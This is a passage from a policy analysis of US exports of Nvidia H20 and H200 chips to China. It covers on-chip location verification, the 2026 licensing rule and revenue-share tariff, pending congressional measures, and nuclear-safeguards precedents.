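A 2026 indictment shows how inspections can go wrong. US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with Super Micro, a server maker, conspired to smuggle chips to China and put non-working replica servers in their place. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the replicas carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Attestation would have helped, because a replica cannot produce the missing chip's signature. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a quick check of serial numbers first, then requesting a signed reply from powered-on machines.

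Inspectors could also issue random return requests, which would give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send specified chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time, and staff there could check it for signs of tampering before returning it. Data centers already replace broken chips, so removing a few more would not disrupt them much.

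### How ready are the methods?

Avellar and Grunewald rated ten near-term methods. Most are not chip features, but they could supply the outside evidence that on-chip features need.

| Method | What it checks | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Location | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspections | Location | Established | High | Invasive |
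| Fixed video cameras | Location | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup only |
| Video tours directed by an auditor | Location | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | Location | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Signal timing | Location | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| Stricter customer checks | Buyer | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
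| Audits of customer checks | Buyer | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparing declared use with line of business | Use | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Audits of compute supplied to each customer | Use | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not test results. A "high" rating is supposed to mean that even a well-funded group linked to a state would find the method hard to evade. That seems generous for signal timing, given the private cables and compromised landmarks that Avellar and Grunewald themselves describe. The rating is more convincing when inspections back up the timing checks. A study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, summarized on the center's *export controls* page, similarly recommends timing checks supplemented by a small number of physical inspections.

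Ansari's taxonomy sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness: deployable now, near-term, needing research and development, and speculative. Cloud billing records and coarse monitoring of a data center's power consumption are deployable now. On-chip metering, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and enforcement built into hardware are among the least mature, although a treaty would need them most. Ansari adds that such features could be put into most of the world's chips because a few companies control advanced chipmaking. That control may not last much longer than the features would take to develop.

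### What Nvidia offers

Data center operators can already use Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026, mainly to help operators find overheating, idle or faulty chips. According to Nvidia (2026), the customer installs a small open-source program on its servers, which sends data about the chips to an Nvidia cloud service. The tool also checks whether the firmware has been altered. It estimates location partly from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

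Nvidia's monitoring software only reports information, and Nvidia cannot use it to disable a chip, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Jacobs doubted that it would do much against smuggling while customers could decline to install it. Nvidia has since made it harder to decline. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enroll to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips.

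On 30 November, Nvidia said that it would require the tool for all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in AI computing) outside the United States. These companies would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips during BIS audits, and Nvidia would continue to check customer sites after delivery. At the time, the tool covered more than 100,000 data center chips, a small fraction of what Nvidia ships in a quarter.

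According to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia did not give a start date or explain how the audits would establish location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia also did not announce a penalty for companies that fail to comply. For the Chinese cloud company's H200s, the missing attestation would be the larger weakness, because the program would run on servers the company controls. Without signatures from the chips, an outsider would have little protection against false data.

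### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips. The association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Foster, who cosponsors the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account of Nvidia's view. He said the company's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", Newsroom America reports. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his version, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). A sponsor's memory of a private conversation is not strong evidence by itself, but the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based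 location checks "technically feasible to develop".

Evidence beyond the H100 prototype also supports Foster on the narrow question of whether the checks can work at all. Reuters reported in 2025, citing two people familiar with Google's operations, that the company already tracked the location of AI chips across its data centers. The bill would accept facility inspections or sworn company statements as well as signal timing, so the requirement as a whole seems feasible.

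The association has a better case when it calls the technology untested. Google tracked chips in its own data centers, where nobody had a reason to deceive it. No published trial shows how often timing checks would miss a determined smuggler or wrongly flag an honest customer. The Center for AI Safety replies that trade associations are demanding proof at global scale while opposing the deployment that would provide it. Nvidia's requirement for overseas neoclouds could now provide some of that proof, if Nvidia or BIS publishes the error rates.

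## What happened when the United States allowed H20 and H200 sales?

The United States has twice let Nvidia sell restricted AI chips to China, and is not known to have required continuing evidence from the chips in return. Both times, Chinese companies received far fewer chips than Nvidia had hoped to sell them.

### The H20 in 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the performance limits in US export rules, so at first it could sell the chip in China without a license. In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require one. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess H20 stock and purchase commitments, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2025). On its August earnings call, Nvidia said it had sold about $650 million worth of H20s to a customer outside China in the previous quarter (AlphaStreet transcript).

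In July, Washington reversed course and agreed to license H20 sales. In August, Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth to China that quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved, but it left these sales out of its forecast (Fortune, 2025). By late October, it had earned only about $50 million from H20s under the new licenses, or roughly 4,000 chips at an assumed price of $12,000 each.

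US permission was no longer enough for Nvidia to sell the chips in China. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia in July over alleged backdoors in the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, and state media then ran a campaign calling the chip unsafe and outdated.

### Licenses for the H200

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the much stronger H200 to approved customers in China, with a share of the proceeds going to the US government. BIS issued a formal rule allowing this on 13 January 2026.

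Nvidia pressed for faster approval and lighter license conditions. On a call that month, its general counsel, Tim Teter, told officials drafting the conditions that he had discussed them with Trump, adding, "He wants this to go fast." Semafor reported the call, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). A requirement to identify cloud customers before shipping would be a deal-killer, Teter said. BIS replied that agencies routinely work with companies on license conditions and that four departments approve the final versions. Kessler, the head of BIS, also pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

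In November 2026, Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made the license records public. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000, or about 26%. The records run from December 2025 to 11 May 2026 and include the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X.

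The largest buyers were internet companies. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that BIS approved 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, plus about the same number of AMD chips for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. BIS also approved nearly 25,000 Nvidia chips and 75,000 AMD chips for DiDi, a ride-hailing company. A license for the imaginary cloud company's 100,000 chips would therefore have been large but comparable to real ones.

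Some of the approvals cast doubt on how well BIS had checked the customers. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all on the Pentagon's 2026 list of Chinese military companies, accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). Being on that list doesn't prove that a company would give its chips to the Chinese military, and the US government knew who these companies were.

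BIS approved New Matrix to assemble H200s into servers, but New York Times reporters found the company's listed Beijing address empty, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). Its owners had ties to a private equity fund that Washington had blacklisted in 2024. Mast called New Matrix and a second company, Maginfra, fronts for smuggling. The reporters' findings do not prove his claim, but they suggest that BIS approved New Matrix without learning who was behind it.

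### How many chips arrived?

None of the approved chips had shipped as of May, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in mid-July that deliveries were still negligible even though Washington had licensed more buyers.

The first substantial deliveries came in the summer. A Reuters report of 19 August, carried in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), said that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in the preceding weeks. These are the only deliveries to mainland China with a published number, and they total about 20,000 chips, or about 2% of the number BIS had approved by May.

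Nvidia sold more than that, but it reported revenue, not chip counts. The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) reports that H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data center revenue in the quarter that ended on 26 July. That means less than $890 million, or fewer than 30,000 chips at the $30,000 price assumed earlier. Mathur's *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (2026) reports that sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, which would be 80,000 chips at the same price.

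Together these figures suggest that Nvidia had sold Chinese customers between 80,000 and 110,000 H200s by late October. This total probably includes the 20,000 chips delivered in the summer. The estimate depends heavily on the price, and at $25,000 per chip the upper end would be about 130,000. The total would be lower if some of the revenue came from complete servers or other Hopper products. The estimate excludes any AMD deliveries.

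A reasonable estimate is therefore about 100,000 chips, the same number the imaginary cloud company ordered. That is a little over a tenth of what BIS had approved by May and would add less than 4% to ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total compute.

Some of these chips may not have reached the mainland. Goel reports in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* that Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, and that Chinese regulators told them they could use the chips in Hong Kong. Goel also reports that Nvidia held about 500,000 H200s in stock in August, mainly for Chinese customers. That stock may explain the 600,000 chips that Reuters later located in Hong Kong. If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 at $30,000 each, it would have earned $18 billion, several times what it reported, so most were probably unsold.

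On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was "no longer shipping licensed Hopper data centre products to China". She gave no reason. Nvidia had already been leaving China out of its data center forecasts, and the $2.4 billion was only about 2% of its data center revenue for the quarter. The company could give up the Chinese market, at least for a while, without much effect on its business.

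### The case for selling

The administration defended the H200 decision mainly as a way to hold back Huawei. According to Free Malaysia Today's *US gives green light to Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, led the argument that American chips would discourage Chinese competitors from redoubling their efforts to catch up with Nvidia and AMD. If a Chinese cloud company can buy H200s, Huawei loses the sale and the help of the customer's engineers, who would have found faults in its chips and written software for them.

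Nvidia's argument for the sales is about developers. Most AI programmers use CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and moving a large project to Huawei's chips can require months of rewriting and tuning. A company whose engineers and programs rely on CUDA therefore has a reason to buy Nvidia chips again. On the August 2025 call, Nvidia said it wanted to "win the support of every developer" so that American technology could become the world's standard. The sales also help pay for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

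In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares Huawei to foreign satellite manufacturers. In 1998 he voted to put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and those manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US restrictions. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

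Those figures show that Huawei was growing quickly, but they don't show that US restrictions caused its growth in 2026. In December, Washington had moved to allow H200 sales, and Beijing was at least partly responsible for the lack of deliveries. American controls may well have started the push for Chinese chips years earlier, as the satellite example suggests. If so, lifting some of those controls in 2026 did not reverse that push.

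This fits what Tang and Tran of the Institute for Security and Technology found, which was that the H200 policy did not appear to change China's drive to replace American technology. They wrote their memo in February 2026, before any H200 had shipped under the new rule, so it offers evidence about Beijing's intentions but not about how sales affected Chinese developers. The small deliveries later that year bore out their expectation that Beijing would ration imports.

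A shortage of Chinese chips also weakens the argument that American sales take revenue from Huawei. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips and been allocated 16,000, according to a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an H200 sale does not reduce its revenue, because another company would buy any chips that ByteDance didn't. American sales would then mostly add to China's total compute, and would displace Huawei chips only once Huawei could make more than its customers want.

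The administration has better evidence that Chinese developers still depend on Nvidia. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train a model on Huawei chips and went back to Nvidia's for training, but used Huawei's for inference. Chinese companies in general were moving inference to domestic chips faster than training. But this dependence survived years of export controls, so it is hard to attribute to permissive sales. More sales might prolong it by giving engineers less reason to make Huawei's chips work for training. That seems plausible for individual companies, but less so for the Chinese government, which can tell them what to buy.

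The case for market dependence is also hard to reconcile with the bargain. To keep developers dependent on American chips, Nvidia would have to sell a large number with few conditions. Tang and Tran warn that each additional layer of monitoring could shorten the period in which American companies influence China's AI industry, by giving Chinese buyers another reason to switch. Anyone who wants to sell chips mainly to keep China dependent should therefore be wary of demanding intrusive evidence in exchange, and any seller who does demand it has to offer enough performance to make up for it.

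### The GAIN AI Act

Congress tried to limit the sales from the start. In 2025, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given US companies the first chance to buy advanced AI chips before their makers could sell them to China. The bill would not have banned sales outright, but American orders could have taken up the whole supply when chips were scarce.

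Supporters tried to attach the GAIN AI Act to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the bill that sets US defense policy. Congress passes the NDAA every year, so adding a measure to it can help the measure pass when it might fail by itself. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against the GAIN AI Act with White House support, and negotiators dropped it from the NDAA for fiscal year 2026.

The January 2026 rule kept part of the idea by requiring Nvidia to certify that it had enough H200s available in the United States and by capping China's share. However, the administration could change that rule without Congress, which it could not do with a law.

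### The three measures of 2026

Mast introduced a stronger bill, the AI Overwatch Act. His committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026, over Sacks's opposition, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. The approved version would require a license for chips above one performance threshold, let Congress block those licenses by joint resolution, and ban sales to China of chips above a second, higher threshold. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said this would stop Blackwell sales for at least two years, but he regretted that it did not also ban the H200.

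Banks got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version of the fiscal year 2027 defense bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Support for tighter controls grew in November after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company under investigation for suspected chip smuggling. US officials suspected the former executive of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days later after Trump intervened. Lau and colleagues write that his return added momentum to the push in Congress.

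On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed to add three measures to the final defense bill. Eastland reported the measures' terms for Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the private negotiations.

The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centers. Lau and colleagues describe a revised version that circulated in November and would have made the ban on the most advanced chips permanent. Either negotiators later shortened the ban or one of the accounts is mistaken. As Eastland describes it, the 18-month ban would leave H200 sales legal with a license.

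This ban matters more to the bargain than anything that happened to the H200. With it in force, the administration could not offer Blackwell chips in exchange for verification unless Congress included an exception or changed the law.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad, to keep them from being diverted to countries such as China. Nvidia told congressional staff in 2025 that such tracking would require entirely new technology and would be easy to fool, according to former staffers Semafor interviewed. By the time of Scott's approval, Nvidia had announced that many of its foreign customers would have to use Nvidia's own location software.

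This measure would require a form of verification without giving buyers anything in return. A Malaysian data center would have to accept the checks to keep buying the same chips. If the requirement also applied to H200s licensed for China, location evidence would become an ordinary condition of sale, and Washington would not need to offer better chips to get it. Washington would still have to negotiate for evidence about how the chips are used.

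**The MATCH Act** would further restrict the chipmaking machines that foreign companies can sell to China. These companies include Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASML of the Netherlands, whose machines print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The US government would first negotiate with allied governments, then apply its own controls to companies outside the United States. Negotiators replaced a proposed ban on servicing machines already in China with a requirement to get US permission.

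The other two measures concern American chips, while the MATCH Act targets China's ability to make substitutes. If it worked, Huawei would take longer to meet demand, and American chips would be a better bargaining tool because they would remain valuable to Chinese buyers. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the company and the Dutch government have reason to resist it.

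None of this was law on 4 December 2026. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) had compared the bill passed by the full House with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. In early December, negotiators were still finishing the combined bill, and Congress had not released its text. Both chambers still had to pass it and send it to Trump. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the three measures stood a good chance of becoming law, but their terms could differ from the early reports.

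### What the sales tested

No H20 or H200 license is known to have required continuing on-chip verification. The January rule did not require it, and the reported arguments between Nvidia and US officials were about customer checks. BIS can add conditions to individual licenses without publishing them, so an undisclosed requirement is possible, but it seems unlikely given what Nvidia had been telling Congress about location tracking and the limits of its own monitoring tool.

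The sales are still evidence about several things the bargain would need. Chinese companies wanted the chips, judging by Nvidia and AMD's applications to sell 3.4 million of them. Washington was willing to relax a major restriction within weeks of a presidential decision. BIS struggled to establish who some of the buyers and assemblers were, even when it had their applications, which strengthens the argument for evidence that does not depend on a customer's paperwork. Beijing also limited imports of a chip that had no known monitoring.

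The low number of deliveries does not show whether China would accept on-chip verification, because Chinese officials never had to choose between an ordinary H200 and a better chip with checks. Beijing might object more strongly to a monitored chip because it fears espionage. But the H200 was already two generations behind Nvidia's best, so Beijing might accept some monitoring in exchange for a chip that Huawei could not match for years.

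A direct test would give them that choice, perhaps by offering a few thousand Blackwell chips for one civilian data center, on terms both governments had published. If Trump signed the AI Overwatch Act in December 2026 with an 18-month ban and no exception for verified chips, the United States could not make that offer before June 2028.

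## Does a revenue share do the work of a verification condition?

A revenue share brings the US government money but no information about who uses the chips or how. The $750 million tariff on the imaginary order would be the same whether the cloud company trained a shopping assistant or a weapons-targeting system. Limits on quantity or quality restrict even a dishonest buyer. Evidence from the chips could reveal a buyer's broken promises in time for the seller to withhold later deliveries.

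### How the government collects its share

In August 2025, President Trump agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H20 in return for 15% of the revenue, and AMD accepted similar terms for its MI308 chip. Trump said he had first asked for 20%, according to the Tax Policy Center. The center also cites a Wall Street estimate that the deal would raise about $2 billion, which would have required more than $13 billion in sales. Tom's Hardware reported that month that the White House was still working out how the payments would work and whether they were legal. By late October, Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from newly licensed H20s, and 15% of that is $7.5 million.

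For the H200, Trump raised the share to 25% and turned it into an import tariff, due when the chips arrive in the United States for testing. In January, the proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Trump, 2026) exempted chips for US data centers, research, startups and most other domestic uses, so the tariff falls mainly on chips that will be re-exported. US importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export (known as drawback), but the proclamation rules this out.

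Chinese companies had reportedly ordered 2 million H200s. At a reported price of $27,000 each, the chips would cost $54 billion, and a 25% share would be $13.5 billion, or about 0.26% of federal tax revenue in 2025. The real sum is likely to be much smaller because BIS caps the number of chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026) put the maximum at about $6.75 billion. Nvidia's H200 sales to China through late October 2026 came to between $2.4 billion and $3.3 billion, so the 25% share would be $600 million to $820 million if customs officials valued the chips at their sale price.

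Some of this money may come from Nvidia instead of its customers. Dong (2026) points out in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that Nvidia has acknowledged it might not be able to pass on the 15% charge for the H20. If the same is true of the 25% tariff, the Chinese side gives up even less for the chips than the tariff suggests.

### Is the charge legal?

The US Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State". The government could argue that the H20 was shipped from Taiwan to China, not from a US state. According to Dong, the Supreme Court has not settled whether the ban covers such sales. Sending the H200 through the United States let the government call its charge an import tariff, but it also made each sale an export from US soil, which strengthens the constitutional objection.

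The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) gives arguments for and against the tariff. In its defense, customs officials collect it on arrival, it might apply to a few chips that stay in the country, and it would not apply to a chip made in the United States and sold to China. Opponents can answer that the H200s enter the country only because BIS requires the test, and that nearly all other chips are exempt. The Supreme Court has struck down taxes on the shipping documents and marine insurance of exported goods because they burdened the act of exporting.

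The government may charge exporters a "user fee" for a service, but the fee has to roughly match the value of the service, and a percentage of the chips' value does not. In 1998 the Supreme Court rejected a "user fee" on export cargo because it looked too much like a tax, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?*.

A second objection is based on the Export Control Reform Act, the law that gives BIS its powers, under which "no fee may be charged in connection with" an export license application. Dong argues that the tariff is such a fee, collected at customs instead of by the licensing office. The reply is that the tariff rests on a different law, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which allows the president to "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Supreme Court upheld import charges under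 Section 232 in 1976. But a duty on chips that are imported only to be re-exported does little to reduce American dependence on foreign chips, the threat Trump cited. Supporters can answer that the duty gives Nvidia a reason to make its export chips in the United States.

As of March 2026, no court appeared to have interpreted the fee ban, according to the Congressional Research Service. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that Kendler, a former export-control official, called the authority for the 15% deal "murky".

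The objections look strong, mainly because the tariff applies to so little besides chips bound for China, but a court may never fully consider them. Nvidia has the clearest grounds to sue but little reason to do so, since the government could respond to a defeat by denying the licenses. Dong thinks rival chipmakers, cloud companies, other Nvidia customers and some states could sue instead. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in Delaware in January 2026, but to obtain company records rather than to end the arrangement.

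Requiring on-chip evidence would avoid most of this dispute, because BIS can already attach conditions to a license and would collect no money. Charging buyers for verification could raise the dispute again. A charge that covered only the timing servers might be constitutional as a user fee but still violate the ban on license fees, so Nvidia or Congress would probably have to pay for verification.

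### The January 2026 rule, clause by clause

BIS combined limits on what China can receive with promises about what happens to the chips afterward. The limits and the promises differ in how much effect they still have once the chips have crossed the border.

| Condition | What the exporter supplies | After the chips reach China |
|---|---|---|
| Performance limits | A certificate from a US laboratory | The check ends at the border, but the hardware limit remains |
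| Volume cap of 50% | Sales figures for the United States and China | The check ends at the border, but the limit on supply remains |
| No delay to US orders, no diversion of factory capacity | A certification with supporting data | The check ends at the border |
| No military, intelligence or weapons use | A confirmation | The duty continues without regular evidence |
| Customer checks and a list of remote users | The buyer's procedures and the list | The duty continues; the rule requires no usage logs |
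| No unauthorized transfer of model weights | A verification, through the buyer if necessary | The duty continues without technical monitoring |
| Physical security | A description of the buyer's measures | The rule requires no inspections |

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no stake in the sale beyond its fee. It confirms the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed.

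CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimated that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s, 85% of them to US customers. The volume cap is half of US sales, or 850,000 chips. The same method gives AMD's MI325X a cap equal to about 41,000 H200s, yet BIS approved 75,000 AMD chips for DiDi alone. Either AMD had sold far more chips in the United States than CNAS thought, or BIS approved more than the cap allows AMD to ship. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because export licensing records are normally confidential.

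The clause on American supply may be the hardest to satisfy honestly. The chief executive of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the chips, had described its advanced capacity as "about three times short" of demand, and the H200 uses the same production lines as Blackwell. Selling H200s already in a warehouse would not reduce American supply, but making new ones for export probably would. McGuire argues in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* that BIS would block most or all of the exports if it applied the rule faithfully, and would leave the original security concerns unaddressed if it applied the rule loosely.

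The clauses on use rely on the Chinese cloud company to describe its customers to Nvidia, and on Nvidia to certify that description to BIS. If the cloud company lies, Nvidia may certify a false description without knowing it. McGuire notes that the Commerce Department would struggle to prove that any certification was knowingly false.

CNAS adds that Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and security services, so Alibaba is unlikely to report a customer Beijing wants to protect. The ban on military users is also hard to apply company by company. CNAS cites a study in which nearly three-quarters of the organizations that won several AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms with no declared state ownership.

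IAPS argues that the threat of refusing future sales means little to a buyer who has already received hundreds of thousands of chips. BIS seems to have partly addressed this by limiting each buyer to 75,000 H200s, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*. Under that limit, the hypothetical order would have to shrink by a quarter. A buyer who wants more chips later has a reason to comply, but only if BIS can detect violations.

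*Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* (Goel, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department defended its licensing by pointing to the rule's "significant additional national security-related requirements". That description is fair as far as the paperwork goes. The requirements also give BIS the names of customers to investigate and legal grounds for punishing an exporter it catches lying.

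### Empty offices

The New York Times findings about New Matrix and Maginfra, which The Business Times republished, are the best public evidence on how well BIS's review works.

New Matrix was 17 months old in November 2026. When BIS approved it, its registered address was a compound on the edge of Beijing that thousands of other firms use. It later changed that address to the empty office that the reporters visited. The managers of the industrial park had no record of the company, and its website named no staff.

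A reporter who visited Maginfra's address found a small locked room with a few chairs and empty desks. Analysts told the Times they believed Maginfra was an offshoot of Inspur, a server maker that the US government has blacklisted for working with the Chinese military. The two companies share staff and patents.

The newspaper also found military connections among licensed buyers. Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology operates partly from a data center owned by Range, a cloud company that serves a provincial defense bureau's satellite program. Relatives of Range's founder are among Yindun's executives.

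None of this proves that a chip went to the wrong place, and a young company can have an empty office for innocent reasons. But a phone call or a visit would have raised the same questions before BIS issued the licenses. Front companies are a known problem in this industry. CNAS reports that Huawei probably used a firm named Sophgo to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC.

The rule has a gap because its clauses on physical security and customer screening apply to the final recipient, while New Matrix and Maginfra were approved to handle the chips on the way. On-chip location checks would help with part of this problem by showing whether the chips later came online near the declared data center. They would not reveal who owned New Matrix, so a verified sale would still need someone to check the companies.

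### Limits on China's total compute

Some critics of the rule would rather limit China's overall compute than rely on promises about particular chips. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, proposed this in a letter to the commerce secretary (House Select Committee on the CCP (2025)). He would let American companies sell China chips no more than marginally better than the best one it makes at commercial scale. This "rolling technical threshold" would cover processing performance, performance density, connection speed and memory bandwidth, and it would rise as Chinese chips improved. He would also cap China's total compute, including its own chips, at 10% of America's.

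Phillips-Robins and Tan put the actual ratio between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. They would aim for about 8 or 9 to 1, which leaves room for more sales.

Such limits work without any help from the buyer, but the US government has to know how much compute China already has, and estimates depend heavily on what analysts count. If American companies own about 14 million H100-equivalents, or 70% of a world total of 20 million, a 10-to-1 ratio would allow China 1.4 million, and an 8-to-1 ratio would allow 1.75 million. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world total, or about 1 million, which would leave room for several times the 100,000 H200s in the order. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million includes smuggled and rented chips. That makes the ratio 5 to 1, so either limit would stop all sales.

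Estimates of Chinese production vary just as much. The Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. CNAS averaged two conflicting forecasts and expected China to produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. One forecast assumed a shortage of high-speed memory would limit Huawei to 300,000 of its 910C chips that year. Huawei reportedly shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first six months, though some may have been weaker models or old stock.

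Moolenaar wants US intelligence agencies to produce an estimate every year. Phillips-Robins and Tan reply that the agencies are not set up for this kind of commercial analysis, and that one mistake in an annual figure could lead officials to wrongly approve or block a year's orders. Chips sold because of the mistake would stay in use for years after someone corrected it. They suggest deciding in advance which error would be worse. A government that mainly fears underestimating China should choose a stricter ratio.

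A ratio also allows more exports as American compute grows, and CNAS estimates that this compute has historically about tripled each year. If it grew from 14 million H100-equivalents to 42 million, the 10% limit would rise from 1.4 million to 4.2 million. A fixed limit on the number of exports would instead let America's lead widen.

On-chip verification would add little to these estimates. It could show how many licensed chips were still working, but the largest uncertainties are about smuggled chips and chips that China makes itself.

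The quality threshold could also make a verification deal harder to reach, because a chip barely better than Huawei's is a weak reward for accepting outside checks. Such a chip might still appeal to companies that cannot get enough Huawei chips, as DeepSeek reportedly could not, but Beijing would have less reason to agree.

### Money now, verification later

Selling chips for money first makes it harder to ask for verification later. The buyer would then be offered the same chip with checks added, which is a worse deal, and the US government would have tariff income to lose. If BIS revoked the license for the hypothetical order after 40,000 chips, the government would lose $450 million in tariffs on the other 60,000. That is a small sum for the US Treasury, but an administration that had advertised the revenue might still be reluctant to give it up.

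By selling an exception for cash, Washington has also made it easier for Beijing to dismiss a demand for on-chip checks as another opening bid. The United States used to reject Chinese attempts to bargain over security controls, and former officials worried that the H20 deal contradicted this practice, according to the Congressional Research Service.

BIS could in principle require both a revenue share and on-chip verification on the next license, and the laboratory visit would be a convenient time to record each chip's identity and firmware. But the visit also adds to Chinese suspicion. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) says Beijing is reportedly worried that H200s contain hidden vulnerabilities because they pass through US territory so that the US government can collect its 25%. A monitoring feature approved during the same stop would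 probably look worse to Beijing.

Washington could instead offer to waive the tariff on verified chips. The waiver would be worth up to $7,500 per chip, and the United States would not have to sell anything more powerful than an H200. But the discount would appeal mostly to the cloud company. Beijing objected in 2026 over concerns about security and its own chipmakers, and a lower price would make it harder for Huawei to compete.

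## Has access to technology been traded for inspection before?

Governments have traded sensitive technology for inspection since the 1950s, first with nuclear reactors and then with supercomputers. The checks worked best on a few large machines that the buyer could not easily replace. China has allowed some checks on American exports since 1998, but the original terms let China decide when they happened and who took part.

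### Reactors for safeguards

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that countries get help with civilian nuclear technology if they kept it civilian. O'Keefe treats the speech as the foundation of later nuclear rules and institutions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries keep the technology civilian. Operators keep accounts of their uranium and plutonium. Inspectors compare these accounts with their own measurements, and also use seals and cameras.

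Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept checks, called safeguards, on all their civilian nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognizes their right to nuclear energy and commits its members to share equipment and knowledge.

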